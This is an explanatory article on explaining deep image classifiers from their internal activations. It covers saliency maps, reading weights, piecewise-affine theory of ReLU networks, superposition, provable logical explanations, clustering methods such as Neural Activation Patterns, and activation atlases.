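# Explaining deep learning classifiers from their activation patterns

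## Inputs, weights and activations as places to look for an explanation

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes, such as "school bus" or "tench". The most accurate classifiers are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic, called weights, are learned from example pictures rather than set by a programmer. The network's scores come without an explanation, and interpretability research tries to supply one. One branch of this research studies activations, the numbers that the network's internal parts output while it processes a picture. Researchers run many pictures through a trained classifier, record the activations, and look for patterns that a person can name.

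Besides the activations, a researcher can look for an explanation in the input, by marking the parts of a picture that mattered to the answer, or in the weights, which can be read without any pictures. What each approach can explain depends on what happens between the picture and the answer, so it helps to follow a single picture through the network.

### One picture through a network

In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) described ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that later studies of activations often use as a test case. They trained it on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. The input is a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. The first layer slides 64 filters across it, each seven pixels square, in steps of two pixels. At each position, a filter multiplies the pixel values beneath it by its weights and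 adds up the products. After a rescaling step, the ReLU function replaces negative results with zero. The output is 64 grids of 112 by 112 numbers, one per filter.

Each of those 64 outputs is a unit, which is the general word for one component of a layer's output. Researchers also call a unit a channel in a convolutional layer like this one, and a neuron in a dense layer, where each unit is a single number. A unit's activation is its value for one picture, which is either a number or a grid.

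Later layers run filters over the grids of the layer before. The grids shrink and the units multiply: 256 units with grids of 56 by 56, then 512, then 1,024, and finally 2,048 units with grids of 7 by 7. The network averages each of these last grids down to one number, and a dense layer turns the 2,048 averages into 1,000 class scores:

$$S_c = \sum_{k=1}^{2048} w_{ck}\,\bar{a}_k + b_c$$

Here $\bar{a}_k$ is the average activation of unit $k$, $w_{ck}$ is the weight from that unit to class $c$, and $b_c$ is a constant. The softmax function converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to one, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest number.

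A convolutional layer applies the same filter across the whole picture, so a unit that responds to wheels does so wherever they appear, and its grid of activations roughly shows where the wheels are. ReLU sets negative inputs to exactly zero, so a researcher can record which units were on for a picture and which were off.

A vision transformer has much less of this structure built in. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the picture into square patches and treated each patch like a word in a sentence. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Their smallest model turns each patch into a token, a vector of 768 numbers, and adds a class token that corresponds to no patch. It computes the class scores from the final state of this class token. Twelve layers follow. In each layer, twelve parallel attention heads let every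 token take in information from all the others, and then a small dense network with 3,072 hidden units processes each token separately. Both steps add their result to the token's running vector, which researchers call the residual stream.

"Unit" could mean one of the 768 components of the residual stream or one of the 3,072 hidden units, and some researchers study whole attention heads instead. A component or hidden unit outputs 197 numbers for a picture, one per token. Arranging the 196 patch values in a 14 by 14 grid produces something that looks like a channel's map, but the likeness is loose. Attention spans the whole picture from the first layer on, so the value at a patch may depend as much on the far side of the picture as on the patch itself. The smooth function that these networks use in place of ReLU also leaves hardly any exact zeros.

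### What each object of explanation can answer

Suppose the network's answer is "school bus". Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, asked which pixels had the most influence on that score. In a linear model the answer would be trivial, since each pixel has its own weight. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one particular picture $I_0$ a linear approximation will do:

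$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

A pixel's importance is the size of its entry in $w$, taking the largest of the three colour values. One backward pass through the network computes the importance of every pixel. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, instead covered parts of the input image and measured how the output changed. Both are attribution methods, and the picture such a method produces is called a saliency map.

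A saliency map shows where in an image the evidence for a classification lay. If the bright area covers a bus, the map does not show whether the classifier relied on the colour, the wheels or the row of windows. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, make this criticism of most existing methods, and *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) makes the more general point that attribution does not reveal what features the network computes internally.

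Weights stay the same for every picture and determine what the network could compute on any input. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) uses only weights, and no pictures, to study the vision half of CLIP, a model trained on pictures paired with text. The method takes a weight matrix from each attention head, finds the directions along which the matrix acts most strongly, and matches those directions to words. CLIP is convenient for this because its training places words and pictures in one shared space. In an ordinary classifier, a weight of 0.3 between two internal units means very little unless we know what the two units respond to.

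Olah's rule in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* is to understand the neurons first, then the weights that connect them. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) followed this order in *Zoom In*, which studied InceptionV1, an older convolutional network. They first established that certain units detect curves, using evidence that included photographs and synthetic drawings. They could make sense of the weights between an early curve detector and a later one only after this. Those weights are strong positive values arranged in the shape of the curve.

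Activations record what the network computed on the inputs somebody tried. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) compares working from weights alone to reading a program rather than observing a computation. By the same comparison, activations are like a log from running that program.

Chen and colleagues tested how well weights and activations identify the features that affect a classifier's accuracy. For three vision transformers, they trained a second network to reproduce part of the computation using a large set of more readable features. They then scored the link between any two features in three ways: by the weights between them, by how often both were active together, and by the product of the two. For 50 ImageNet classes, they took the ten upstream features with the strongest links, replaced their activations with average values, and measured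 accuracy again. CLIP's accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.48 when they chose the features by weights alone, to 0.50 when they used joint activity alone, and to 0.22 when they used the product. The ranking was the same for the other two transformers, but the drops were smaller. Fifty classes is a small sample, and replacing random features raised CLIP's accuracy to 0.66, so differences of a few hundredths are not meaningful, but the fall to 0.22 is well outside that noise. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that large weights often connect features that rarely occur in the same picture, so the network almost never uses those links.

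### From activations to statistics

The probe dataset is the set of pictures that a researcher runs through the model. It can be the training set, the test set or something else. The activations of one layer can be arranged in a table with a row for each picture and a column for each unit. Each row is an activation pattern, the response of the whole layer to one picture, and each column records the responses of one unit across the probe dataset. Much of the work on activations amounts to reading this table by rows or by columns.

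In a convolutional layer, every cell of the table holds a grid, which researchers usually reduce to one or two numbers first. *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski, 2022) compares four ways to do this: the maximum, the range from minimum to maximum, the mean, and the mean together with the standard deviation, which measures spread. The choice matters because a small, intense patch and a faint texture across the whole picture can have the same mean. For example, a 7 by 7 grid with the value 49 in one cell and zeros elsewhere has a mean of 1, as does a grid with the value 1 in all 49 cells. Their maxima are 49 and 1, and their standard deviations are about 6.9 and 0.

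Researchers then summarise again, this time down a column. The most common summary keeps only the handful of pictures with the highest activation, and a person looks at them and tries to name what they have in common. Other summaries average the activations over the pictures of one class, or keep the full distribution, including the weak and middling responses that a list of top pictures leaves out.

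Storing every activation takes a lot of space. For the 50,000 validation pictures of ImageNet, the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 gives about 102 million numbers if each channel's grid is averaged to a single value, and about five billion if the grids are kept. *Cluster Paths* (2025) notes that a method that compares each new picture with stored training activations has to hold them all in memory, whereas gradient saliency maps need almost no storage but take a backward pass for every picture.

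A concept is a property, such as stripes or water, that a person uses to name a column or a group of rows. Many units are hard to name. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in InceptionV1, 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. They looked for a shared visual quality that might explain the mixture and found none. Units that respond to several unrelated concepts are called polysemantic. A short list of the top pictures for 4e:55 could easily show only cats, which would hide its other meanings. Polysemantic units also make weights harder to interpret. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them could reflect any of 25 connections.

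A single unit can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several different features, so some researchers look instead for directions, which are weighted combinations of a layer's units, and treat each direction as one feature. The usual explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units, but *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes ways in which a unit can be polysemantic without superposition.

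### Explaining a prediction and describing a layer

Asking why a network called a particular photograph a school bus is different from asking what a layer has learned to tell apart, but the literature on activations does not consistently separate the two questions. Simonyan and colleagues did. They produced saliency maps, each of which applies to a single photograph, and also generated artificial images that maximise a class score and so show the network's general notion of that class.

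Many activation methods are meant only to describe layers. Bäuerle and colleagues group pictures that produce similar activation patterns, and they state that they did not design the method to explain predictions. A reader can easily miss this restriction because the output, a set of pictures with a name such as "vehicles", looks like a reason for a prediction.

In ResNet-50's score formula, unit $k$ adds exactly $w_{ck}\,\bar{a}_k$ to the score of class $c$. If the unit responds strongly to water but its weight for "tench" is zero, a description of the layer should mention water, but an explanation of the answer "tench" should leave that unit out. At the last layer, one multiplication gives the unit's effect on the score. In earlier layers, a unit's effect passes through many non-linear steps before it reaches the score, so finding it takes a gradient or an experiment.

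### The case for activations, and the doubts about it

Proponents value activations mainly because they show the intermediate steps between input and classification. Olah and colleagues report that in InceptionV1 a car detector draws on wheels and windows, and a dog-head detector on eyes, snout, fur and tongue. Chen and colleagues trace one school bus photograph through CLIP from colours and textures such as "blue" and "grid", through "wheels" and "windows", to "school bus". A saliency map cannot show this sequence because it explains the output only in terms of pixels.

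The methods also work on networks that are already trained. Bäuerle and colleagues' procedure needs no retraining or labels, and it took about an hour per layer on the large networks using one per cent of ImageNet's training pictures. A single result also covers many inputs, whereas a saliency map covers only one. This helps somebody who wants to know whether a classifier has a general flaw and would otherwise have to page through thousands of maps.

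One drawback of using activations is that the explanation depends on the probe dataset. If the dataset contains no boats, no statistic will reveal that a unit responds to boats. Bäuerle and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and add that different subsets of the data can produce different groups. Gentile and colleagues' main argument for reading weights instead is that an explanation based on activations inherits any biases in the images.

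A unit can also be active without influencing the answer. Recording activations can show that a unit's activity correlates with a concept, but testing whether the classifier uses the unit requires an intervention such as ablation, which sets the unit's activation to zero or to its average and measures how the output changes. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) makes the related criticism that earlier work on vision models is informative about what a network encodes but doesn't show how the information travels from one part to another.

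Researchers developed most of these methods on convolutional networks, where a unit is a natural thing to study. Gentile and colleagues warn that single neurons are hard to interpret, especially in large models, because they often encode several unrelated concepts. *A Distributional View* adds that neurons lack a privileged basis, meaning that nothing in the network makes a single unit more natural to read than a mixture of units. The objection is strongest for a transformer's residual stream, where hardly any step acts on the 768 components one by one, the way ReLU acts on channels. Many researchers therefore no longer read a vision transformer's units directly. They first train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a few active features from a large learned set, and look for concepts among those features. The explanation then depends on how well the autoencoder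 rewrites the activations.

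## What theory says activations can reveal

Some questions about activations can be answered from the arithmetic of the network, without an experiment. The answers are cleanest for networks built from ReLU units, and a network with two inputs and three hidden units is large enough to show most of them:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\qquad h_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$$

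$$s=h_1+h_2+0\cdot h_3-0.5$$

The network outputs "different" when the score $s$ is positive and "same" when it is negative. The first two units are never on together, and their activations sum to the distance between the inputs, so the output depends on whether $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ by more than 0.5.

| Input | $h_1, h_2, h_3$ | On/off pattern | Score | Gradient of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
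| (2, 1) | 1, 0, 3 | on, off, on | 0.5 | (1, −1) |
| (4, 1) | 3, 0, 5 | on, off, on | 2.5 | (1, −1) |
| (1, 2) | 0, 1, 3 | off, on, on | 0.5 | (−1, 1) |
| (2, 2) | 0, 0, 4 | off, off, on | −0.5 | undefined |

The gradient lists how fast the score rises with each input, and gradient saliency maps display these numbers. At (2, 2) the score has a kink, so it has no gradient there. Most software treats the slope of ReLU at zero as zero, so it would return (0, 0) and produce a blank map, even though moving either input by more than 0.5 changes the answer.

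The inputs (2, 1) and (4, 1) have the same gradient, and hence the same saliency map, but their activations differ and one score is five times the other. The inputs (2, 1) and (1, 2) have the same score, but different units produce it, which the score alone does not show.

Unit $h_3$ shows that a unit can be strongly active without affecting the answer. It has the largest activation on all four inputs, with an average of 3.75 against 1 for $h_1$ and 0.25 for $h_2$, but setting it to zero changes nothing. Setting $h_1$ to zero at (2, 1) moves the score from 0.5 to −0.5 and flips the answer. Ablation experiments are needed to find out how often real networks contain units like $h_3$.

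The same unit also carries information about the input. When $h_1$ and $h_3$ are both on, their sum is $2x_1$ and $h_3-h_1$ is $2x_2$, so the input can be recovered exactly from the layer. Someone who looks for $x_1+x_2$ in this layer will correctly find that the layer encodes it, even though the classifier does not use it.

### One affine function for each on/off pattern

The on/off pattern determines which units ReLU sets to zero. For all inputs that share a pattern, the score is therefore the same affine function, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. In the small network, for example, the pattern on, off, on means that $h_1$ is $x_1-x_2$ and $h_2$ is zero, so the score is $x_1-x_2-0.5$ for every input with that pattern.

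The derivation for a deeper network is the same. Layer $\ell$ computes $z^{(\ell)}=W_\ell\,a^{(\ell-1)}+b_\ell$ from the previous layer's activations and outputs $a^{(\ell)}=\mathrm{ReLU}(z^{(\ell)})$, starting from the input $a^{(0)}=x$. For a given pattern $p$, let $D_\ell$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit of the layer that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. Then $a^{(\ell)}=D_\ell z^{(\ell)}$ for every input with this pattern. With one hidden layer, substitution gives

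$$s(x)=W_2D_1(W_1x+b_1)+b_2=(W_2D_1W_1)\,x+(W_2D_1b_1+b_2)$$

and repeating the substitution through $L$ layers gives

$$s(x)=A_p\,x+c_p,\qquad A_p=W_LD_{L-1}W_{L-1}\cdots D_1W_1$$

where the constant $c_p$ collects the biases, each multiplied by the matrices that come after it. The gradient of $s$ is $A_p$. All inputs with the same pattern therefore share a gradient, and the linear approximation behind Simonyan and colleagues' saliency maps is exact for as long as no unit switches on or off.

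Convolutional networks fit this scheme if each cell of a channel's grid counts as a separate on/off switch. For a max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, the activation pattern must also record which cell was largest. In ResNet-50, the rescaling steps are affine after training and averaging is linear, so the classifier is also piecewise affine.

But the on/off pattern does not determine the class. The input (1.2, 1) has activations 0.2, 0 and 2.2, the same pattern as (2, 1), but its score is −0.3, so the network classifies the two inputs differently. This matters for the algebraic approach in *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes* (Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla, 2026), which collects the on/off patterns that examples of one class produce and translates all the missing patterns into polynomial equations. The paper's theorem states that an input belongs to the class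 exactly when its pattern satisfies the equations. Its small example is a network for XOR, which should answer 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. The equations for this network are easy to read and require the OR unit to be on, the AND unit to be off, and exactly one input to be 1.

The theorem works in that example because the pattern includes the binary inputs and so uniquely identifies the input. It fails when the inputs are real-valued and the pattern includes only hidden units, since (1.2, 1) and (2, 1) satisfy the same equations. Yerrapati and colleagues also applied the method to the hidden units of a network for MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. For that network, the equations describe which patterns a class produced but are not a test for membership in the class.

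A second theorem of theirs states that the equations stop changing after enough examples. This must be true because a network has finitely many patterns, but the theorem doesn't give a usable number for how many examples are enough. The MNIST network has 64 hidden units in one layer and 16 in the next, which allows $2^{80}$ patterns, or about $10^{24}$.

In general, $n$ units allow up to $2^n$ patterns, but not all of them occur. The worked network has eight conceivable patterns, of which six occur, two of them only along the line $x_1=x_2$. Geometry limits the count, since $n$ lines can cut a plane into at most $1+n+n(n-1)/2$ pieces. But for ResNet-50, whose input has 150,528 dimensions, the limit is still enormous. Its first layer alone has 802,816 on/off cells, so the number of conceivable patterns has more than 240,000 digits. Nobody can list the affine pieces of such a classifier. Two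 different photographs will almost never have exactly the same pattern, so an explanation that covers many pictures has to group similar activations.

This theory does not cover vision transformers, because their smooth activation function has no sharp switch between on and off. Attention also multiplies the tokens by weights that depend on the tokens, so the network would not be affine even if every hidden unit had a fixed state. Straight segments can approximate a smooth activation function, but the number of possible patterns then grows still faster, because each unit has more than two states (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025, *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*).

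### Different weights, same classifier

Activations depend on arbitrary features of how a network stores its computation, such as the order of its units. Swapping $h_1$ and $h_3$, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the activations for the input (2, 1) from (1, 0, 3) to (3, 0, 1) but leaves every score unchanged. Anyone comparing two separately trained networks therefore has to match units by what they respond to rather than by number.

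Scale is arbitrary as well. For any positive constant $c$,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(c\,z)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$$

so multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ has no effect on the classifier. Taking $c=10$ for the second unit gives

$$h_2'=\mathrm{ReLU}(10x_2-10x_1),\qquad s=h_1+0.1\,h_2'+0\cdot h_3-0.5$$

At (1, 2) the second unit's activation is now 10 instead of 1, which makes it larger than $h_3$. Rankings of units by mean activation and of connections by weight size would both change, even though the two networks give the same output for every input.

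The rescaling also changes the distances between activation patterns, which affects any method that groups pictures by those distances. In the original network, the patterns for (2, 1) and (1, 2) are 1.41 apart, while those for (2, 1) and (4, 1) are 2.83 apart. After the rescaling, the first distance is 10.05 and the second is still 2.83. A grouping algorithm could therefore put (2, 1) with (1, 2) in the original network and with (4, 1) in the rescaled one.

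Rescaling does not change the on/off pattern or the input gradient. It also preserves the order of pictures ranked by a single unit's activation, so lists of a unit's top pictures stay the same. To compare units, a researcher can divide each unit's activations by their standard deviation over the probe dataset, which cancels the factor of 10. Methods that read weights directly have the same problem unless the weights are corrected to match.

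Normalising puts $h_3$ on the same scale as $h_1$, even though $h_3$ has no effect on the score. Multiplying each activation by the unit's outgoing weight avoids this problem, because the product is unaffected by rescaling and is zero for $h_3$. This works only because the units feed directly into the score, as they do in ResNet-50's last layer.

The scaling rule holds exactly for ReLU but only approximately for the smooth activation functions in most transformers. Swapping hidden units in these transformers, along with their weights, still leaves the output unchanged.

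### More features than units

Each hidden unit of the worked network computes one thing that is easy to state. A layer that has to keep track of more features than it has units cannot be that tidy. Suppose a layer with two units stores three features, "stripes", "water" and "wheels", each as a direction in the plane, with 120 degrees between any two:

$$f_{\text{stripes}}=(0.5,\ 0.87),\qquad f_{\text{water}}=(-1,\ 0),\qquad f_{\text{wheels}}=(0.5,\ -0.87)$$

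The layer's activations are the sum of the directions of the features in the picture. They can be negative, as in a transformer's residual stream. A later layer can recover a feature by multiplying the activations by that feature's direction, adding up the products and applying ReLU. For a picture with only stripes, the activations are (0.5, 0.87). The sum is 1 for stripes and −0.5 for each of the other two features, and ReLU turns −0.5 into zero, so the later layer recovers all three features correctly from two numbers.

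The arrangement fails when a picture contains more than one feature. Stripes and wheels together produce the activations (1, 0), from which the later layer reads both features at half strength. If all three features are present, the activations cancel to (0, 0), the same as for a picture with none of them.

Whether superposition is worthwhile for a network depends on how often features appear together. If each of three features appears independently in one picture in a hundred, only about one per cent of the pictures with any of them have more than one. If each appears in half of all pictures, overlaps are more common than single features. Superposition is therefore worthwhile when features are rare, and most things an image classifier must recognise are absent from most photographs.

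Reading the layer one unit at a time is confusing. The first unit has the value 0.5 for both stripes and wheels, so its value doesn't distinguish them. It reaches 1 on the unusual pictures that contain both, and these top pictures might suggest that the unit detects bicycles in front of fences. Water would never appear among the top pictures because its effect is negative, even though it changes the unit's value more than stripes or wheels do alone. Ablating the unit would damage the record of all three features. No single unit corresponds to a feature here, but each feature can be read perfectly along its own direction when it occurs alone.

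Polysemantic units can arise without superposition when two features lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the two units. Both units then respond to both features, even though the features do not interfere and the layer has a dimension for each. A rotation would give each feature its own unit, but no rotation can do that for three features in two dimensions. Researchers train sparse autoencoders because they do not know the feature directions in advance.

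### Explanations that come with a guarantee

Since a ReLU network is exactly affine for each on/off pattern, some researchers have tried to build explanations that are provably correct. Monke and colleagues convert the whole network into a decision tree. Each split tests whether one hidden unit is on, and each leaf holds the affine function for the pattern that leads to it. The full tree would be far too large, so their algorithm, RENTT, runs a dataset through the network and then builds only the branches that at least one example follows. On those examples, the tree and the network give the same outputs up to rounding.

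RENTT takes two numbers for each input feature from a leaf. A feature's effect is its entry in $A_p$, and its contribution is the effect multiplied by the feature's value. In the worked network, the input (2, 1) has effects of 1 and −1 and contributions of 2 and −1. The contributions and the constant −0.5 add up to the score of 0.5. The input (4, 1) has the same effects, but its contributions are 4 and −1.

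Monke and colleagues tested small networks. For eight of the nine datasets, the hidden layers had 8 and 4 units, and the trees had between 39 and 398 nodes. The ninth dataset describes patches of forest with 54 features, and its network had hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. Its tree had 7,638,684 nodes for 581,012 rows of data, or about 13 nodes per row, so it is a poor summary. They extrapolate that a network with 10,000 hidden units would need between 31 and 630 gigabytes of memory. ResNet-50's first layer has 80 times as many on/off cells as that network has hidden units. The theory covers convolutional networks, but the implementation handles only fully connected ones, in which every unit takes input from the whole previous layer. An input with a new pattern has no path through the tree until someone adds one from the original network.

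The effects are the entries of the gradient, so one backward pass can compute them for any single input without a tree. The tree's main contribution is to group and count examples that share an affine function, which could point to regions where the network saw little training data.

Monke and colleagues also use their numbers as the ground truth to judge popular methods such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate the importance of input features from the outputs. On classification tasks, the relative errors of these methods range from about 1,700 to over 10,000 per cent. Part of this gap comes from different definitions of importance, so I would not read the figures as a measure of how wrong the other methods are. For example, when the network computes the absolute value of a single input, SHAP and RENTT differ only by a constant offset of 0.5, which arises because SHAP measures from a different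 baseline.

Another kind of guarantee covers a region of inputs. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation of a class as a logical formula for which every input that satisfies it gets that class. For the answer "different" at (2, 1), one such formula is "$x_1$ is above 1.75 and $x_2$ is below 1.25". This formula is correct, but it limits $x_1$ and $x_2$ separately and excludes (4, 3), which gets the same answer for the same reason. The formula "$x_1-x_2$ is above 0.5" includes (4, 3) and states the relationship the network checks.

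Labbaf and colleagues find formulas of the second sort with a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. They give it two contradictory statements: the input is exactly this example, and the network assigns the input to some other class. A technique called Craig interpolation then extracts a third statement from the proof of the contradiction. This statement follows from the first, still contradicts the second, and mentions only the variables they share, which are the network's inputs. It describes a region that contains the example and in which every input gets the same class as the example.

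For a network with 50 hidden units that predicts heart attacks from 13 medical measurements, most versions of the method took 0.04 seconds and produced 51 inequalities. One version's explanation could be cut to about four inequalities in 17 seconds. For an MNIST network with 200 hidden units, an explanation took about ten seconds and typically had 209 inequalities over 784 pixels, and attempts to shorten these explanations timed out. Depth was the main obstacle, because running time rose steeply as layers were added in tests with up to four hidden layers of 50 units.

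This method does not use the example's activations, so the solver has to consider both states of every unit, even though the example determines which state each unit is in. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) instead fixes some or all hidden units in their states for the example, which leaves the solver a much simpler network, and adds the conditions for those states to the final formula. This is sound because the simpler network and the original are the same function wherever the added conditions hold.

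A less strict version only sets which state the solver tries first. A hybrid method searches for a slightly altered input that the network classifies differently. It then fixes the units that have the same state for both inputs and leaves the rest free.

In the worked network, fixing all three units in their states at (2, 1) leaves the score $x_1-x_2-0.5$ and the conditions that $x_1-x_2$ and $x_1+x_2$ are positive. The explanation becomes "$x_1-x_2$ is above 0.5 and $x_1+x_2$ is positive". The classifier checks only the first condition. The second appears because $h_3$ was on at (2, 1), and it excludes inputs such as (−1, −2), which get the same answer. A formula can therefore be provably sufficient for the answer and still include a condition the classifier does not use, so sufficiency alone does not make an explanation faithful.

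Kolárik and colleagues tested fully connected networks with 1 to 14 hidden layers of 50 units on MNIST and two datasets of small colour pictures, CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs of GTSRB. The earlier method never finished on networks with more than four layers. The new methods handled considerably deeper networks within limits of 10 or 15 minutes per picture. However, fixing every unit caused time-outs on the deeper MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, where the hybrid did better. With 200 units per layer, more of the methods timed out.

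On heart-attack networks with one to four layers, every guaranteed region that the gentler method found lay inside the region found by fixing all units, although one would expect fixing units to shrink the region. Kolárik and colleagues suggest that the fixed pattern still leaves plenty of room and that the solver generalises more easily from simpler conditions. For this comparison they used a version of interpolation that stays close to the example. With other versions, neither region usually contained the other.

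Computing these explanations for current classifiers is still a long way off. The largest of the 50-unit-wide networks has 700 hidden units and 3,072 inputs, while ResNet-50's first layer alone has 802,816 on/off cells and 150,528 inputs. Kolárik and colleagues leave convolutional networks to future work. The solver also works with exact real numbers, whereas a deployed network rounds at every step. A single explanation can fill hundreds of megabytes. Other software can turn it into a picture that shows, for instance, how far the pixels of a digit may darken before the guarantee no longer holds, but the formula itself describes pixel values, not concepts such as stripes or wheels.

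## Observing whole layers by grouping inputs with similar activations

Nobody can compute guaranteed explanations for a network as large as ResNet-50, and two photographs almost never produce the same on/off pattern in it. To describe one of its layers, researchers can still group photographs with similar activations and compare them. This means grouping rows in the table of activations, which has one row per photograph.

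More commonly, researchers take one unit's column and list its top pictures. Bäuerle and colleagues object that a layer uses its units in combination, so a separate list for each unit misses what the combinations represent. In the two-unit layer that stored stripes, water and wheels, the first unit alone cannot separate stripes from wheels because its activation is 0.5 for both. The whole rows can separate them, since the second unit's activation is 0.87 for stripes and −0.87 for wheels. A group of pictures may also have a weak response in common, which a list of top pictures leaves out.

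### Neural Activation Patterns, step by step

Bäuerle and colleagues record the activations of one layer of a trained network for every picture in a probe dataset. In a convolutional layer, a dog at the top left and the same dog at the bottom right produce different grids of activations. To remove this difference, they reduce each grid to its maximum, its range, its mean, or its mean and standard deviation, none of which depends on position.

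They then divide each unit's values by the largest absolute value that the unit reaches on the probe dataset:

$$\hat a_{i,u}=\frac{a_{i,u}}{\max_j |a_{j,u}|}$$

Here $a_{i,u}$ is the summarised activation of unit $u$ for picture $i$. The division removes each unit's arbitrary scale and keeps zero at zero, which matters because Bäuerle and colleagues read a zero as the absence of a feature. One weakness is that a single picture sets the scale. If an unusual picture drives a unit to 100 and all the others stay below 1, their normalised values for that unit are below 0.01, and the unit hardly affects the grouping.

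Bäuerle and colleagues group the inputs with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds regions where many points lie close together and leaves out isolated points. They ruled out k-means because it requires choosing the number of clusters in advance, and nobody knows how many concepts a layer has. DBSCAN, an older relative of HDBSCAN, needs a density threshold, and one that suits one network may not suit another. HDBSCAN builds a tree in which small, dense clusters sit inside larger, looser ones. Bäuerle and colleagues keep only the smallest clusters, with a minimum of five pictures each, because larger ones were hard to interpret by eye.

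For each cluster, a viewing tool shows the pictures, starting with those that belong to it most strongly, along with the spread of every unit's activations. A person has to name each cluster.

Bäuerle and colleagues tried this on two small networks of their own, for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on ResNet-50, ResNet-50 V2 and Inception V3, all pretrained on ImageNet. For the ImageNet networks, they usually sampled one per cent of the training pictures, or about 12 per class. A group must contain at least five pictures, so a group within a single class needs nearly half of that class's sample. The method will therefore usually miss rare varieties within a class.

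Some clusters are easy to name. The first layer of the MNIST network separates handwritten 1s that lean left, lean right or stand straight. In ResNet-50, a photograph of a moving van belongs to a cluster of objects in nature at an earlier layer, then to a cluster of vehicles, and finally to a cluster of moving vans.

A late block of ResNet-50 V2 has a cluster of pictures of people holding fish, and some of the final layer's fish clusters also contain only such pictures. When Bäuerle and colleagues looked at the training photographs for "tench", nearly all of them showed a person holding the fish. They suggest that the network may have learned the context rather than the fish. The cluster is a good reason to suspect this but doesn't prove it, because any layer that separates tench from other classes will group these photographs, whether it responds to the person, the fish or both. Distinguishing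 these possibilities would require pictures of tench under water and of anglers with empty hands.

To check whether other people would name the clusters similarly, Bäuerle and colleagues showed eight machine-learning practitioners the groups from several of their figures and asked for short titles. Agreement was high; for one group of MNIST digits, the practitioners gave titles like "straight line" or "straight one". The study was informal and covered groups picked for the paper, so it did not measure how many of a layer's clusters people can name. Bäuerle and colleagues also concede that people may agree on a concept other than the one the model uses.

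### How the summary statistic changes the groups

The choice of summary changes how catalogue photographs with an artificial white background cluster. In an early layer of Inception V3, using either the maximum or the range puts these photographs in the same cluster as ordinary scenes that contain a bright area. This is expected, since a unit that responds to white can reach the same maximum on a white shirt as on a blank background. Using the mean separates the catalogue photographs from the scenes but spreads the photographs over three clusters. Using the mean and standard deviation together puts most of them in a single cluster.

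Across layers, using the mean, with or without the standard deviation, produced the most clusters. Leaving the grids unsummarised produced fewer clusters, most of which also appeared under the other settings. Bäuerle and colleagues recommend the mean for finding many groups and the mean with standard deviation for keeping them distinct. Clustering summaries also takes less computation. In ResNet-50's last convolutional layer, each picture is represented by 100,352 values if the grids are kept, 4,096 with the mean and standard deviation, and 2,048 with the mean alone.

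All four summaries lose information about which units respond at the same place. Suppose a layer has separate units for red, green, cars and bushes. A red car beside a green bush could then have the same summaries as a green car beside a red bush.

### Maps built from single positions

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, avoided this loss by recording the values of all of a layer's units at only one position in each picture. They ran a million ImageNet training pictures through InceptionV1, choosing a random position away from the edges each time. For a middle layer, this gave a million vectors of around 512 numbers. They used an algorithm called UMAP to place the vectors on a flat map so that similar ones tend to be neighbours, then laid a grid over the map and averaged the vectors in each cell.

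An average of 512 numbers means nothing to a viewer, so they turn it into an image. Starting from noise, an optimiser adjusts the pixels until the network's activations point in the same direction as the average. Each cell also gets a class label. For an activation vector $h$, the estimated contribution to the score of class $c$ is

$$h\cdot\nabla_h S_c$$

and the label is the class with the largest average contribution in the cell. The estimate is exact only in the last layer before the scores, and Carter and colleagues describe the labels in earlier layers as sometimes chaotic.

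The map of a middle layer has regions for animal heads, fur, legs on different kinds of ground, water, printed text and people. Sand and water are separate in this layer, and both support the class "sandbar". In the last layer they appear together in one cell. Windows, cranes and water support "fireboat" in a middle layer, although the windows support "streetcar" even more strongly.

The averages can mislead when unlike vectors share a cell, which sometimes happens because a flat map cannot keep all the distances of a 512-dimensional space. In the two-unit layer, the average activation of a picture with stripes and a picture with wheels is (0.5, 0). A picture that contains both gives (1, 0), which has the same direction. Since the optimiser mostly matches direction, the image for a cell with this average could show stripes and wheels together even if no picture in the cell contained both.

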